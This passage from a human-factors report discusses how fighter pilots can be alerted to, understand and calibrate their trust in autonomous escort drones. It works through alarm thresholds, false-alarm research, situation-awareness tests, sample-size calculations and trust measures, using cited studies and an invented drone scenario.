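- **Expectations:** It stays out of missile range and rejoins no more than five minutes late.
- **Score:** 1 for a delay of up to five minutes, then (10 − delay) ÷ 5, reaching 0 at ten minutes. Entering missile range scores 0 whatever the delay.

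The four-minute detour scores 1, a six-minute detour 0.8 and a nine-minute detour 0.2. The six- and nine-minute detours break the same rule, but because their scores differ, the interface could list the six-minute one silently and sound an alert for the nine-minute one.

Envelopes can also describe a group, which matters because a mission can fail even when every aircraft has followed its rules. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, four friendly aircraft attack a ground target defended by three surface-to-air missile sites. Blue 1, 2 and 3 must each destroy one site, and Blue 4 must strike the target. The briefing covers all the known threats. The first three aircraft fly their routes and use their weapons as planned, then leave. Three unbriefed enemy units then arrive, and Blue 4 faces a superior force alone. It can turn back and leave the target standing, or fight and almost certainly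 be destroyed.

An envelope for each aircraft would give Blue 1, 2 and 3 good scores for continuing to their targets, destroying the sites and leaving on the planned route. No single decision caused the failure. The group's envelope instead measures how well the assignment of aircraft to threats compares, at each moment, with the best one available. It can also measure how much too early the group used its time, fuel and weapons.

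That last measure suits a debrief better than a cockpit, because the best moment to use the weapons depended on enemies that nobody knew about, so software could calculate it only afterwards. But during the flight, software could have flagged that Blue 4 still had a target ahead and no escort left, which was true before the enemy arrived.

The fighter could end up in the same position if Wingman 1 and Wingman 2 each detected a different missile site. Both could detour within their limits and leave the fighter with no escort. Two flags reading "within rules" would hide the problem. The interface also needs an envelope for the formation, with the expectation that at least one escort stays beside the fighter.

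Phillips and colleagues propose envelopes for evaluating missions and report no test with operators, so nobody knows yet whether a pilot could use such a score in flight. Experts still have to choose the expectations and the scoring, but they can start with the few situations that matter most, since an envelope doesn't have to cover everything to be useful.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Software can detect a change of route or a broken time limit with near certainty. Unusual behaviour and untested conditions are matters of degree, so the designer has to set a threshold, and any threshold produces some false flags and some misses.

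Suppose that a detector checks 1,000 decision points, meaning moments when a drone makes a choice, and that 20 of them are real departures from expected behaviour. The detector catches 90% of the real ones and falsely flags 5% of the rest:

- True flags: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False flags: 980 × 0.05 = 49
- Share of flags that are real: 18 ÷ (18 + 49) = 27%

Nearly three in four alerts from a seemingly accurate detector are false, because ordinary decisions outnumber departures by 49 to 1. If only two of the 1,000 decisions were real departures, the share of alerts that are correct would fall to about 3.5%.

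Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table assumes that the detector's ability to tell the two kinds of decision apart (its *d′*) stays the same.

| Threshold | Real departures caught | Missed | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 19 | 1 | 98 | 16% |
| Original | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Strict | 15 | 5 | 12 | 56% |
| Very strict | 10 | 10 | 2 | 83% |

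Moving from the original threshold to the loose one catches one more departure but also raises 49 more false flags. That is worthwhile only if missing the departure does more harm than 49 false flags. This may be true when a drone is about to fire on friendly troops, but surely not when it makes a slightly odd turn. A designer can reasonably set different thresholds for departures with different consequences.

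Only a better detector reduces both missed anomalies and false flags. In simulation, Tan and colleagues' detector caught 93.84% of anomalies with a false-positive rate of 2.33%. Applied to the same 1,000 decisions, those rates would give about 19 true flags and 23 false ones, so 45% of the flags would be true. Checking more often would produce more false flags, about 84 an hour with one independent check per second. To account for this, Tan and colleagues let users set the proportion of readings in a short period that must look abnormal before an alert appears.

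A flag that correctly reports a departure may still need no action. If half of the 18 real departures were sensible decisions, only 9 of the 67 flags, or 13%, would concern something the pilot might want to change. This is another reason to show "within rules" on the flag, so that a sensible departure doesn't feel like a false alarm.

### What false alarms do to operators

Alarm researchers distinguish compliance, which means responding when an alert sounds, from reliance, which in this narrow sense means leaving the monitored system alone while the alert is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

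In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tested this on 39 student pilots. Each flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alerts, and another had perfect ones. A third group's alerts included three false alarms and one miss, and a fourth group's included three misses and one false alarm.

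| Measure | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected under high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time under high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

Under low workload, every group detected every failure. When the pilots were busy, those whose alerts included false alarms did worse than those with no alerts. Eye tracking showed that this was because they were slow to check the gauges. Pilots who expected false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert and then spent roughly another seven checking, while pilots with perfect or miss-prone alerts looked after about four seconds. Pilots with miss-prone alerts looked at the gauges more than those with no alerts. They also found fewer of the targets on the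 ground, though that difference may be due to chance.

Three false alarms seem very few to cause so much harm. The experimenters had told the pilots which kind of error to expect, which may explain part of the effect. If so, a briefing about false flags could make a pilot slower to respond to real ones, unless it also explains how to check flags quickly.

False alarms can also reduce reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a moving target centred with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was hard to read. For one group, the alert sounded in all 40 trials with a failure and in 32 of the 40 without one. Because the alert never missed a failure, these students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alert was silent. But they tracked the target significantly worse during silence than students with perfect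 alerts, evidently because they kept checking the gauge. They also took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.4 seconds for students with perfect alerts. Alerts that missed failures made students check the gauge more during silence but didn't slow their response when an alert sounded.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and may come to regard the whole system as unreliable. If so, a single "deviation" light for all four kinds of departure would be a mistake, because false flags for unusual behaviour would make pilots doubt the flags for broken rules, which are nearly always right.

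Being able to check an alarm can prevent much of the damage. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments in which 256 students handled alarms in a simulated chemical plant. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real. The alarm system detected faults equally well in every group, and only the number of faults differed.

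In the first experiment, the students could not check whether an alarm was real. When half or fewer of the alarms were real, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of them. In the second experiment, students could look at the underlying data, which took about eight seconds. They checked most alarms even when only 10% were real, and hardly anyone ignored them. Checking reduced the work they did on their other task, with about 61 orders completed compared with 75 in the first experiment when half or fewer of the alarms were real. Raising the checking time to about 14 seconds made little difference.

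Adding a third task led students to ignore most of the alarms when 10% were real, although checking remained the most common response when 30% were real. That 30% is close to the 27% in the invented calculation, so a pilot with some time to spare might well check such flags. But eight seconds is a long time in a fighter, and the pilot has more to do than these students had, which is another reason to keep the evidence one press away.

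A fairly loose threshold, which produces more false alarms, seems acceptable as long as most flags are real. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe tested alerts for aircraft on a collision course in two experiments with 12 student pilots each. The alerts produced 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second, which used a looser threshold. Pilots in the second experiment told real conflicts from harmless traffic far better (*d′* of 3.38 against 1.89) and also did better at a separate steering task. The researchers could not fully explain the size of the improvement. About 70% of the alerts in the second experiment were real, compared with 56% for Dixon's students with false alarms, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming the same benefit when a much smaller share of alerts is real.

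The pace of the flags also matters. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton et al., reports an experiment in which people picked out target alarms from a stream of others. Performance depended on whether alarms arrived every one, four or eight seconds, but not on whether targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the stream. If Wingman 2's turn triggers several checks at once, the interface should combine them into one flag.

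### Alarms that state how likely they are

A graded alarm has several levels, so the operator can respond at once to a likely problem and treat a doubtful one with more caution. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared three designs with 44 students. Each design produced 68 alerts in 100 trials, and the students could not check any of the alerts.

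| Design | Alerts of each colour, with the share that were real | Alerts the students acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One level | 68 red (43%) | 38 |
| Two levels | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow |
| Three levels | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewest with three. The improvement came from fewer needless responses, but they missed as many real faults as before. With three levels, students in effect treated yellow alerts as "ignore", acting on only one of the 34 on average. This is dangerous because about six of them were real. Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge that a simple alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked equally well.

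A middle alert level did not help pilots in the two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe. It marked aircraft that would pass at about the minimum safe distance, which were the hardest to judge. It made steering worse in the first experiment, and some responses slower when steering was difficult. Unlike the students in the chemical plant, who had no other information, these pilots could see the traffic for themselves, so they learned little from a "maybe" alert, which still took their attention.

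A pilot who receives a flag about Wingman 2 is more like those student pilots, because the pilot can see the map and the evidence. The case for grading the flag by likelihood alone is therefore weak. The flag's level is probably more useful if it also indicates how soon the pilot needs to respond.

### When no flag appears

With the original threshold in the invented calculation, 933 of the 1,000 decisions produce no flag, and 931 of those (99.8%) are ordinary. The other two are among the 20 real departures, but the pilot has no reason to look for them after long experience of unflagged decisions being ordinary.

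High workload makes people more likely to trust the absence of an alarm. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students checked almost none of the "all clear" signals when 98% were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. Students who had a third task to do checked only about 9% when 93% were correct, and only about 30% even when more than a quarter were wrong.

The absence of a report may also mean that no aircraft searched the area. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes software that sends drones to search for incidents such as wildfires and returns pictures to the operator. It failed to find the incident in 11 missions. In five of them, the planned route never passed over the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over it but the software did not report it. An operator who received no report could not have distinguished these failures from each other or from a search where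 there was no incident.

If Wingman 2 has no flag, the drone may be behaving normally, the detector may have missed a departure, the radio link may have failed, or the detector may be switched off. The interface should show when either of the last two has happened. A small mark beside each drone could show which checks are running. When data stop arriving, the mark could turn grey and show the time of the last report. It should never show a green "safe" light, because finding no departure does not establish that the drone is safe.

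Flagging the wrong aircraft may be worse still. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a fault-finding experiment in which software sometimes missed the fault and highlighted a fault-free area instead. This did more harm than the sum of the harm from a miss alone and a false alarm alone. If Wingman 1 were the drone in trouble, a false flag on Wingman 2 would take up the pilot's attention and suggest that the problem had already been found.

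### The flag for Wingman 2

The flag should appear at 14:07:32, when Wingman 2 sends waypoints off the briefed route to its autopilot. If the interface waited until the drone had been 500 metres off the route for three seconds, the flag would appear about seven seconds later, assuming a 30-degree turn at 250 metres per second. The interface needs that slower trigger too, because a navigation fault or jamming can move the aircraft off the route without any new command. In that case the flag should read "Off route, reason unknown".

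The flag appears beside the drone's symbol and reads "Off route, within rules: suspected missile site". The spoken message and map label already explain the turn, and the flag adds only the kind of departure. If the radar is of an unfamiliar type, the system adds "untested radar type" to the same flag instead of showing a second one.

**Urgency.** *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) describes an interface that escalates alerts in three steps. A yellow indicator appears silently as a risk score approaches its threshold, a red one appears with a single chime when the score passes it, and a prompt flashes if the score stays past it for more than ten seconds. The same steps could work in a cockpit, but the timing should depend on the pilot's deadline. The fighter is two minutes from missile range when Wingman 2 turns. If the pilot has not turned when 60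 seconds remain, the warning about the fighter's own course could begin to flash while the flag on the drone stays amber.

The wildlife interface also lets the operator move the threshold with a slider during flight. A pilot annoyed by false flags could raise it and forget to lower it again, so it seems safer for the squadron to set thresholds before take-off.

The pilot can acknowledge the flag, open the evidence or recall the drone before the deadline. Acknowledging the flag stops any sound but leaves the mark on the map. The pilot may also want to put the flag aside. *YA 711 principles for alarm systems design* distinguishes between shelving, suppressing and filtering an alarm. Shelving moves it off the main list temporarily, at the operator's request. Suppressing keeps it out of the main display but available at a more detailed level, and filtering removes it from every part of the system.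 The pilot should be able to shelve the route flag, which returns if the drone's confidence or route changes. The software can suppress trivial departures, such as a 20-second delay, but should not filter any, since the crew may need them in the debrief.

Other departures need different flags:

| Situation | Wording | Urgency | Pilot's main options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-minute detour | "Detour 6 min, limit 5" | Amber, silent | Allow it or recall the drone |
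| Flying on toward a suspected site at 82% | "Rule breach: entering missile range" | Red, chime, then flashing | Order it to turn away |
| Circling with no recorded reason | "Unusual behaviour, reason unknown" | Amber; red if it continues or leaves the fighter exposed | Order it to rejoin, or pass it to a controller |
| Both escorts on detours | "No escort beside you" | Red, chime | Recall one drone, or change the fighter's own route |

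The last flag should go beside the fighter's symbol, because neither drone has done anything wrong. It should appear as soon as the second drone commits to its detour, while the pilot can still call one back.

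## Testing whether operators understand

Pilots' own reports of whether a display helped them understand Wingman 2 are a poor measure of their understanding, because people tend to overrate what they learn from an explanation. Asking pilots is still the easiest method, and their answers can reveal confusing words and symbols.

### Feeling that one understands

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik (2021) tested how well people understood software that predicted whether borrowers would miss a loan payment. A table showed how much each fact about a borrower raised or lowered the prediction. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7, explained the software in writing, predicted its output for new cases and then saw their results.

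The 107 unsupervised online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 on average before they saw any explanations and 4.75 afterwards. They then got an average of 2.66 out of eight predictions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Their average rating hardly changed when they took the test, but it fell to 3.64 after they saw their results. Among 40 other participants supervised by a moderator, 48% lowered their rating as soon as they had to explain the software in writing, compared with 25% of the unsupervised group. Writing an explanation therefore seems to expose gaps in understanding mainly when people put effort into it.

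Ratings can also stay fairly high when the explanation is wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs. The AI looked for a peak or a valley in one stretch of each graph, and shading marked that stretch with varying accuracy. With the least accurate shading, people predicted 52.5% of the decisions correctly, barely better than guessing, but 37% still said they understood how the AI worked. With fully accurate shading, people predicted 69% correctly, and 59% said they understood.

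### Questions during the flight

The best-established objective test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. The experimenter stops a simulator at a moment the pilot can't predict, blanks the screens and asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Most of the right answers come from the simulator's records. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), which gives advice for military tests, recommends deriving the questions from a goal-directed task analysis.

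*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 earlier reviews, suggests SAGAT as current best practice. It cites an analysis by Endsley in which SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies. Endsley was assessing her own method. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) criticized another part of her analysis, on whether situation awareness predicts performance, because it averaged only the significant or nearly significant results. The average correlation was 0.46 for those results and 0.29 for all the reported results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

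SAGAT is partly a test of memory because the screens are blank, so a pilot who knows where to look up a fuel figure may still get the question wrong. Pilots may also watch for missile sites more closely than usual if they expect questions about them. Two studies in Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* indicated that the pauses did not disturb people's normal behaviour.

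SAGAT also covers only what the experimenter asks about. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, had 60 people fly a simulated search mission beside an AI aircraft. One group first read six pages about the AI, another practised with it, and a third did neither. All three groups had similar SAGAT scores, but the questions covered things like where each aircraft was and how much damage it had taken. Knowing how the AI chose its targets would hardly have helped anyone answer them.

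Experimenters can also use the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the pilot answers one question at a time while the flight continues and the displays stay visible. They record both accuracy and speed, since a quick answer suggests that the pilot already knew the answer or where to find it. SPAM is more practical than a freeze in a real aircraft, which can't be paused. But a slow answer may only mean that the pilot was busy, and a pilot who missed a turn can learn of it from the question "Why did Wingman 2 turn?" According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, SPAM detected only 64% of expected differences, and its questions worsened performance or workload in 6 of 15 studies. None of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for such harm found any.

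### Predictions, errors and what-ifs

To test whether a pilot has a good mental model of the drone, the experimenter can describe a new situation and ask what the drone will do. Questions about the current flight don't establish this. Bowers and colleagues used a three-question quiz of this kind. The group with no preparation averaged 1.50 correct answers and the other two groups about 1.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). One question asked whether the AI would favour a quarter of the map that had six more targets than any other. The AI's rule required at least seven more. Cases like this, close to a limit, are the most informative. If Wingman 2 turns in nine of ten test cases, a pilot who always answers "it turns" will score 90% without understanding how the drone decides.

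People can also predict well for the wrong reasons. In the group that saw fully accurate shading, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the AI's decisions, but only 12 named the pattern it used. Nine named a wrong one and two named none. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that some may have understood the pattern without being able to describe it. A pilot with the wrong rule in mind would predict well until that rule and the real one gave different answers. Good predictions also don't guarantee good decisions, and Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warn against relying on substitute tasks such as prediction.

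Another test is whether people can spot the system's errors or weaknesses. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), a system answered questions about pictures that the researchers had secretly altered, while participants saw the full-colour originals. Even with explanations, participants struggled to work out what the system could do, including whether it could recognize colours. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) measures this ability separately from prediction, by asking people which of six ranges of data contains a large error. Wingman 2's pilots could similarly be asked in which of six kinds of terrain its classifier errs most. This test can mislead because people who know that errors are present look harder than they would on a mission. It also has to include correct decisions, because otherwise a pilot could get full marks by calling every decision wrong.

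With a counterfactual question, the experimenter asks the pilot what would have changed the decision. For the turn at 14:07:32, one correct answer is a confidence below 70%. This tests knowledge of the rule, but a pilot may just repeat a figure from the display. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), explanations that gave a range of alternative values significantly improved understanding, but those that gave a single value did not. Even so, people were not necessarily able to reproduce the AI's decisions. The experimenter should therefore ask about a case the pilot has not seen, and get the right answer by rerunning the software with the changed input.

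*Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that tests of prediction and error detection don't directly show whether people understood the explanation. A pilot might predict every turn correctly and still misread the 82%, so the experimenter should also ask the pilot what that figure means.

### Status, reasons and projections

The US Army Research Laboratory used questions during a simulation to compare three displays based on the SAT model. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 college students watch a simulated ground robot travel with a squad of soldiers. There were 15 students in each group:

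- **Group 1** saw the current status of four resources, such as the robot's battery and communications.
- **Group 2** also saw zones that could explain a change in those resources, such as rough ground or radio jamming.
- **Group 3** saw all of this, how certain each zone was, and the expected status of each resource at the end of the route.

The students answered eight questions 18 times each over six scenarios. The table gives average scores for six of the questions and trust ratings out of 77.

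| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green (in good condition)? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource is of least concern? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |
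| Trust before the experiment | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust afterwards | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |

The large differences all come from questions about hazards, which group 1's display did not show, so the right answer for that group was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues considered this unfair and left these questions out when they compared all three groups. If the laboratory scored "I don't know" as correct, the 31% means that students who were not shown a reason usually guessed one.

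On the four questions left in the comparison, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. A combined test found a difference among them (p = 0.014), but follow-up tests did not link it to any one question. Groups 2 and 3 did not differ significantly on the six questions used to compare them (p = 0.978). The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasons or projections improved comprehension. Projections were also unlikely to raise scores, because none of the eight questions was clearly about the future. When the students named the parts of the display they found useful, nobody in group 3 mentioned the predicted status.

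The trust results are similarly weak. On the scale in the table, trust rose only in group 2, and the change in trust differed among the groups (p = 0.045). Follow-up tests found no significant difference between any two groups, and on a second trust scale the change did not differ significantly among the groups (p = 0.677). Workload did not differ significantly either, but the students only had to watch and answer questions. Boyce and colleagues suggest treating the work as a pilot study because the groups were small.

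### A six-question test for Wingman 2

This test and the flight it covers are invented. The simulator freezes at 14:07:52, 20 seconds after the turn, and the screens go blank.

| Level | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which of your escorts has left the briefed route? | Wingman 2 only |
| Perception | Where is the suspected missile site? Mark it on this blank map. | Within 5 km of its position on the display |
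| Comprehension | Why did the escort leave the route? | To avoid a suspected missile site |
| Comprehension | What does "82%" mean? | The software's estimate of the chance that the signal comes from a missile-site radar |
| Projection | If you hold your course, how long until you enter missile range? | 100 seconds; accept 80 to 120 |
| Projection | What will the escort do next if you give no order? | Fly around the site and rejoin the route |

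Each right answer earns one point. The first, third, fourth and sixth questions could offer four choices each, so someone who guessed those and left the other two blank would average one point out of six. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) also gave one point per correct answer when scoring SAGAT, with one question per level for each ground vehicle.

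The team should report the score for each level as well as the total. Two pilots can both score four points, but the one who missed both projection questions may fly into missile range, while the one who missed the map position and the meaning of "82%" may still turn away in time. The team should also add "I don't know" as a choice and count it separately from wrong answers. Both score zero, but a pilot who knows that the reason is missing can ask for it, while one who wrongly blames a navigation fault probably won't.

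If the questions followed every turn, pilots would soon learn to expect them. Some freezes should therefore come when nothing unusual has happened, and some questions should be about the pilot's own fuel or an enemy aircraft.

### Designing the trial

The trial needs pilots with the same training and briefing that real operators would get, and they should pass a short quiz on Wingman 2's rules before they start. General technical knowledge is not a substitute for this preparation. In the experiment by Bowers and colleagues, some participants had read about or practised with the AI aircraft. Among them, those with machine-learning experience scored lower on the quiz than those without it (1.45 against 2.11), possibly because they expected the aircraft to behave like other systems they knew.

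The pilots should fly, use the radio and watch for enemies throughout the test. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased in an inspection task with uncrewed vehicles.

The comparison display should contain the same facts, so that the test isolates the effect of giving reasons. Both groups would see the suspected site, its missile range, the 82% and Wingman 2's new route, but only one would see a statement that the drone turned because of the site. In some scenarios, the drone should turn for another reason, such as a controller's order, while a suspected site is on the map. Otherwise, pilots without the statement could answer correctly by assuming that every turn is to avoid missiles.

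Wingman 2 should also make mistakes in a few scenarios, such as avoiding an airport's radar, but only after a long run of correct turns. The team then counts how many pilots notice each mistake and how many reject good detours.

A few weeks later, the pilots should answer prediction and counterfactual questions about new cases without the display. If those who had seen reasons do no better than the others, the display may still have helped them during the flight, but it did not leave them with a better mental model.

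Finally, the team should choose its main measure before it sees any results. If it tested six independent questions separately and the display had no effect, the chance of at least one result with p below 0.05 would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶).

### What 24 operators can show

The median sample size in the 38 papers that Bakdash and colleagues examined was 24. A study of that size has only a 41% chance of detecting the average correlation of 0.29 between situation awareness and performance, even with a test that looks only for a positive correlation.

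For a comparison of two displays, the smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

difference = 2.8 × *s* × √(2 ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If scores on the six-question test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and each group has 12 pilots, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × 20 × √(2 ÷ 12), or about 23 points, which is more than one question out of six.

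The team could instead have all 24 pilots use both displays. The table shows the chance of getting p below 0.05 with each design, assuming that the difference between a pilot's two scores also has a standard deviation of 20 points.

| True difference | Two groups of 12 | 24 pilots who use both displays |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 9% | 22% |
| 10 points | 22% | 65% |
| 20 points | 65% | Over 99% |

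Having each pilot use both displays requires far fewer pilots, but what they learn about Wingman 2's rules from one display will carry over to the other. This design therefore suits questions about the current situation, provided each display uses different scenarios and half the pilots start with each display. Tests of pilots' mental models need a separate group for each display, with about 63 pilots per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

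Even a larger study can be inconclusive if scores vary more than expected. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group and a standard deviation of 17.3 points. The standard deviation was 23.7 points in the group with fully accurate shading, and the 6.6-point difference between the two most accurate kinds of shading was inconclusive.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't mean the displays are equally good. If the group shown reasons scored 10 points higher in a trial with 12 pilots per group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7 points worse to 27 points better. The team should report that range, not just "no effect".

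Wingman 2's mistakes are the hardest part to study because each pilot sees so few. Suppose 9 of 12 pilots who were shown reasons noticed a mistake, and 6 of 12 pilots who weren't shown reasons did. A difference that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time even if the reasons had no effect. If all 24 pilots noticed the mistake, as many as 12% of pilots in general could still miss one like it.

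## Testing whether trust matches reliability

A pilot can answer every question about Wingman 2 correctly and still depend on it too much or too little. A separate test must measure whether pilots rely on the drone when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a person's trust in a system from the system's trustworthiness. If a new display raises pilots' trust but not the drone's trustworthiness, that trust may have moved closer to the right level or gone past it, and the pilots' ratings can't show which.

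### Two displays and 100 recommendations

In this invented test, two groups of pilots each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| Result | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 16 | 6 |
| Total accepted | 92 | 78 |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 4 = 80 | 72 + 14 = 86 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.80 | 1.81 |

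Display B calibrates trust better, because its pilots' acceptance depends much more on whether the software is right. Display A produces more agreement with the software, and its pilots would probably report more trust, but a pilot who accepted everything without looking would also make 80 correct decisions.

Pilots using display B reject four more good recommendations than pilots using display A, but accept ten fewer bad ones. Display A would therefore be better if rejecting a good recommendation did more than 2.5 times (10 ÷ 4) as much harm as accepting a bad one. That is probably true of Wingman 2's detours but not of a recommendation to fire.

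The number of correct decisions also depends on how often the software is wrong. If it were right 98% of the time and pilots accepted the same shares of right and wrong recommendations, display A would produce 935 correct decisions in 1,000 and display B 896. These totals don't show that display A's pilots would still accept 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations.

Trust also has to change with the situation. Suppose half of the 100 recommendations came over open country and half near airports:

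| Setting | Recommendations that were right | Accepted with display A | Accepted with display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 48 of 50 (96%) | 46 (92%) | 46 (92%) |
| Near airports | 32 of 50 (64%) | 46 (92%) | 32 (64%) |

Display A's pilots trusted the software equally in both places, while display B's pilots became more cautious where it erred more. But an acceptance rate that matches the software's reliability doesn't show that pilots accepted the right recommendations. A pilot who accepted 64% of the airport recommendations at random would match the software's reliability but make only 54% of the decisions correctly. Display B's pilots made 80% correctly if 27 of the 32 recommendations they accepted were right.

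The right amount of reliance also depends on how well the pilot would do alone. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) presents a definition by Okamura and Yamada that compares three probabilities. *P*(auto) is the chance that the software succeeds, *P*(trust) is the user's estimate of that chance, and *P*(man) is the chance that the user would succeed without the software.

- Overtrust: *P*(trust) > *P*(man) > *P*(auto)
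- Undertrust: *P*(trust) < *P*(man) < *P*(auto)

Suppose the software is right 64% of the time near airports, and a pilot who knows the area would be right 75% of the time. A pilot who believes the software is 90% reliable will wrongly defer to it. One who believes it is 70% reliable also overtrusts it, but still makes the better choice of deciding alone.

### Ratings, gaze, heart rate and behaviour

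| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after the mission | The pilot's overall opinion | Trust may have changed since the event that mattered |
| Repeated rating in flight | Rises and falls in trust as they happen | It takes attention, and busy pilots ignore it |
| Gaze | How often the pilot checks the software | A pilot may look for reasons unrelated to trust |
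| Heart rate | Stress or excitement | Danger and hard turns affect it too |
| Observed reliance | What the pilot accepted, checked or overrode | Useful only with a record of when the software was right |

In *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings*, Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024) had scientists judge the quality of the research behind measures of trust in automation, and military pilots judge whether the measures suited aviation. They recommended 28 measures, recommended another 23 with caution and rejected 6.

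Operators' trust ratings can be unrelated to how much they use automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 Army aviators on the four-task simulation that their laboratory also used for its display experiment. The automation was about 70% accurate in two of the five-minute trials and 90% accurate in the other two. The aviators' trust ratings did not predict how long they left it on, and they used it about equally at both levels of accuracy. Their use depended much more on the task, as they chose to hand over the fuel task in 59 of 68 cases but the radio task in only 25.

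That looks like poor calibration, though it may have been sensible. If the automation at 70% accuracy still did better than an aviator handling four tasks at once, leaving it on was right in both conditions. Five minutes may also have been too short for the aviators to notice the difference.

Trust ratings collected during a mission are at least made at the same time as the behaviour they are meant to explain. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) asked 28 people directing search drones to rate their trust from 1 to 5 as they worked. The software suggested routes, which participants could accept unread, check first or reject unread. Their latest rating was related to their choice, and they accepted more suggestions unread when it was high. But the ratings did not predict how well they did on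 the mission. Participants also often ignored the on-screen prompt to rate their trust until a researcher reminded them, and a pilot in combat would have even less time to respond.

Software that inferred trust from gaze would avoid the interruption. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, tried this with eye-tracking data from 22 of the same participants. Their best model classified trust as low or high with 76% accuracy. It identified all the cases of low trust, and 76% of its "low" classifications were correct. These figures are possible only if the model almost never classified trust as high, so always choosing "low" would have scored about the same. The models also had to be trained on each person's own data, because a model meant to work for new people performed poorly.

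Gaze data can show whether a pilot opened and looked at the evidence before accepting a recommendation. A team can use this record of checking without guessing at the pilot's state of mind.

The US military has not yet settled on standard tests. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, reports that the Pentagon set up a centre in 2023 to measure calibrated trust, and that an Army laboratory is responsible for developing standards for AI-enabled weapons.

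### The CAE experiment with four CCAs

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust when Controlling Collaborative Combat* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment that tested trust in almost the setting Wingman 2's pilot would face. CAE, a simulation and training company, put 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 novices in an F-16 simulator. Each participant used a tablet to direct four CCAs against enemy air defences.

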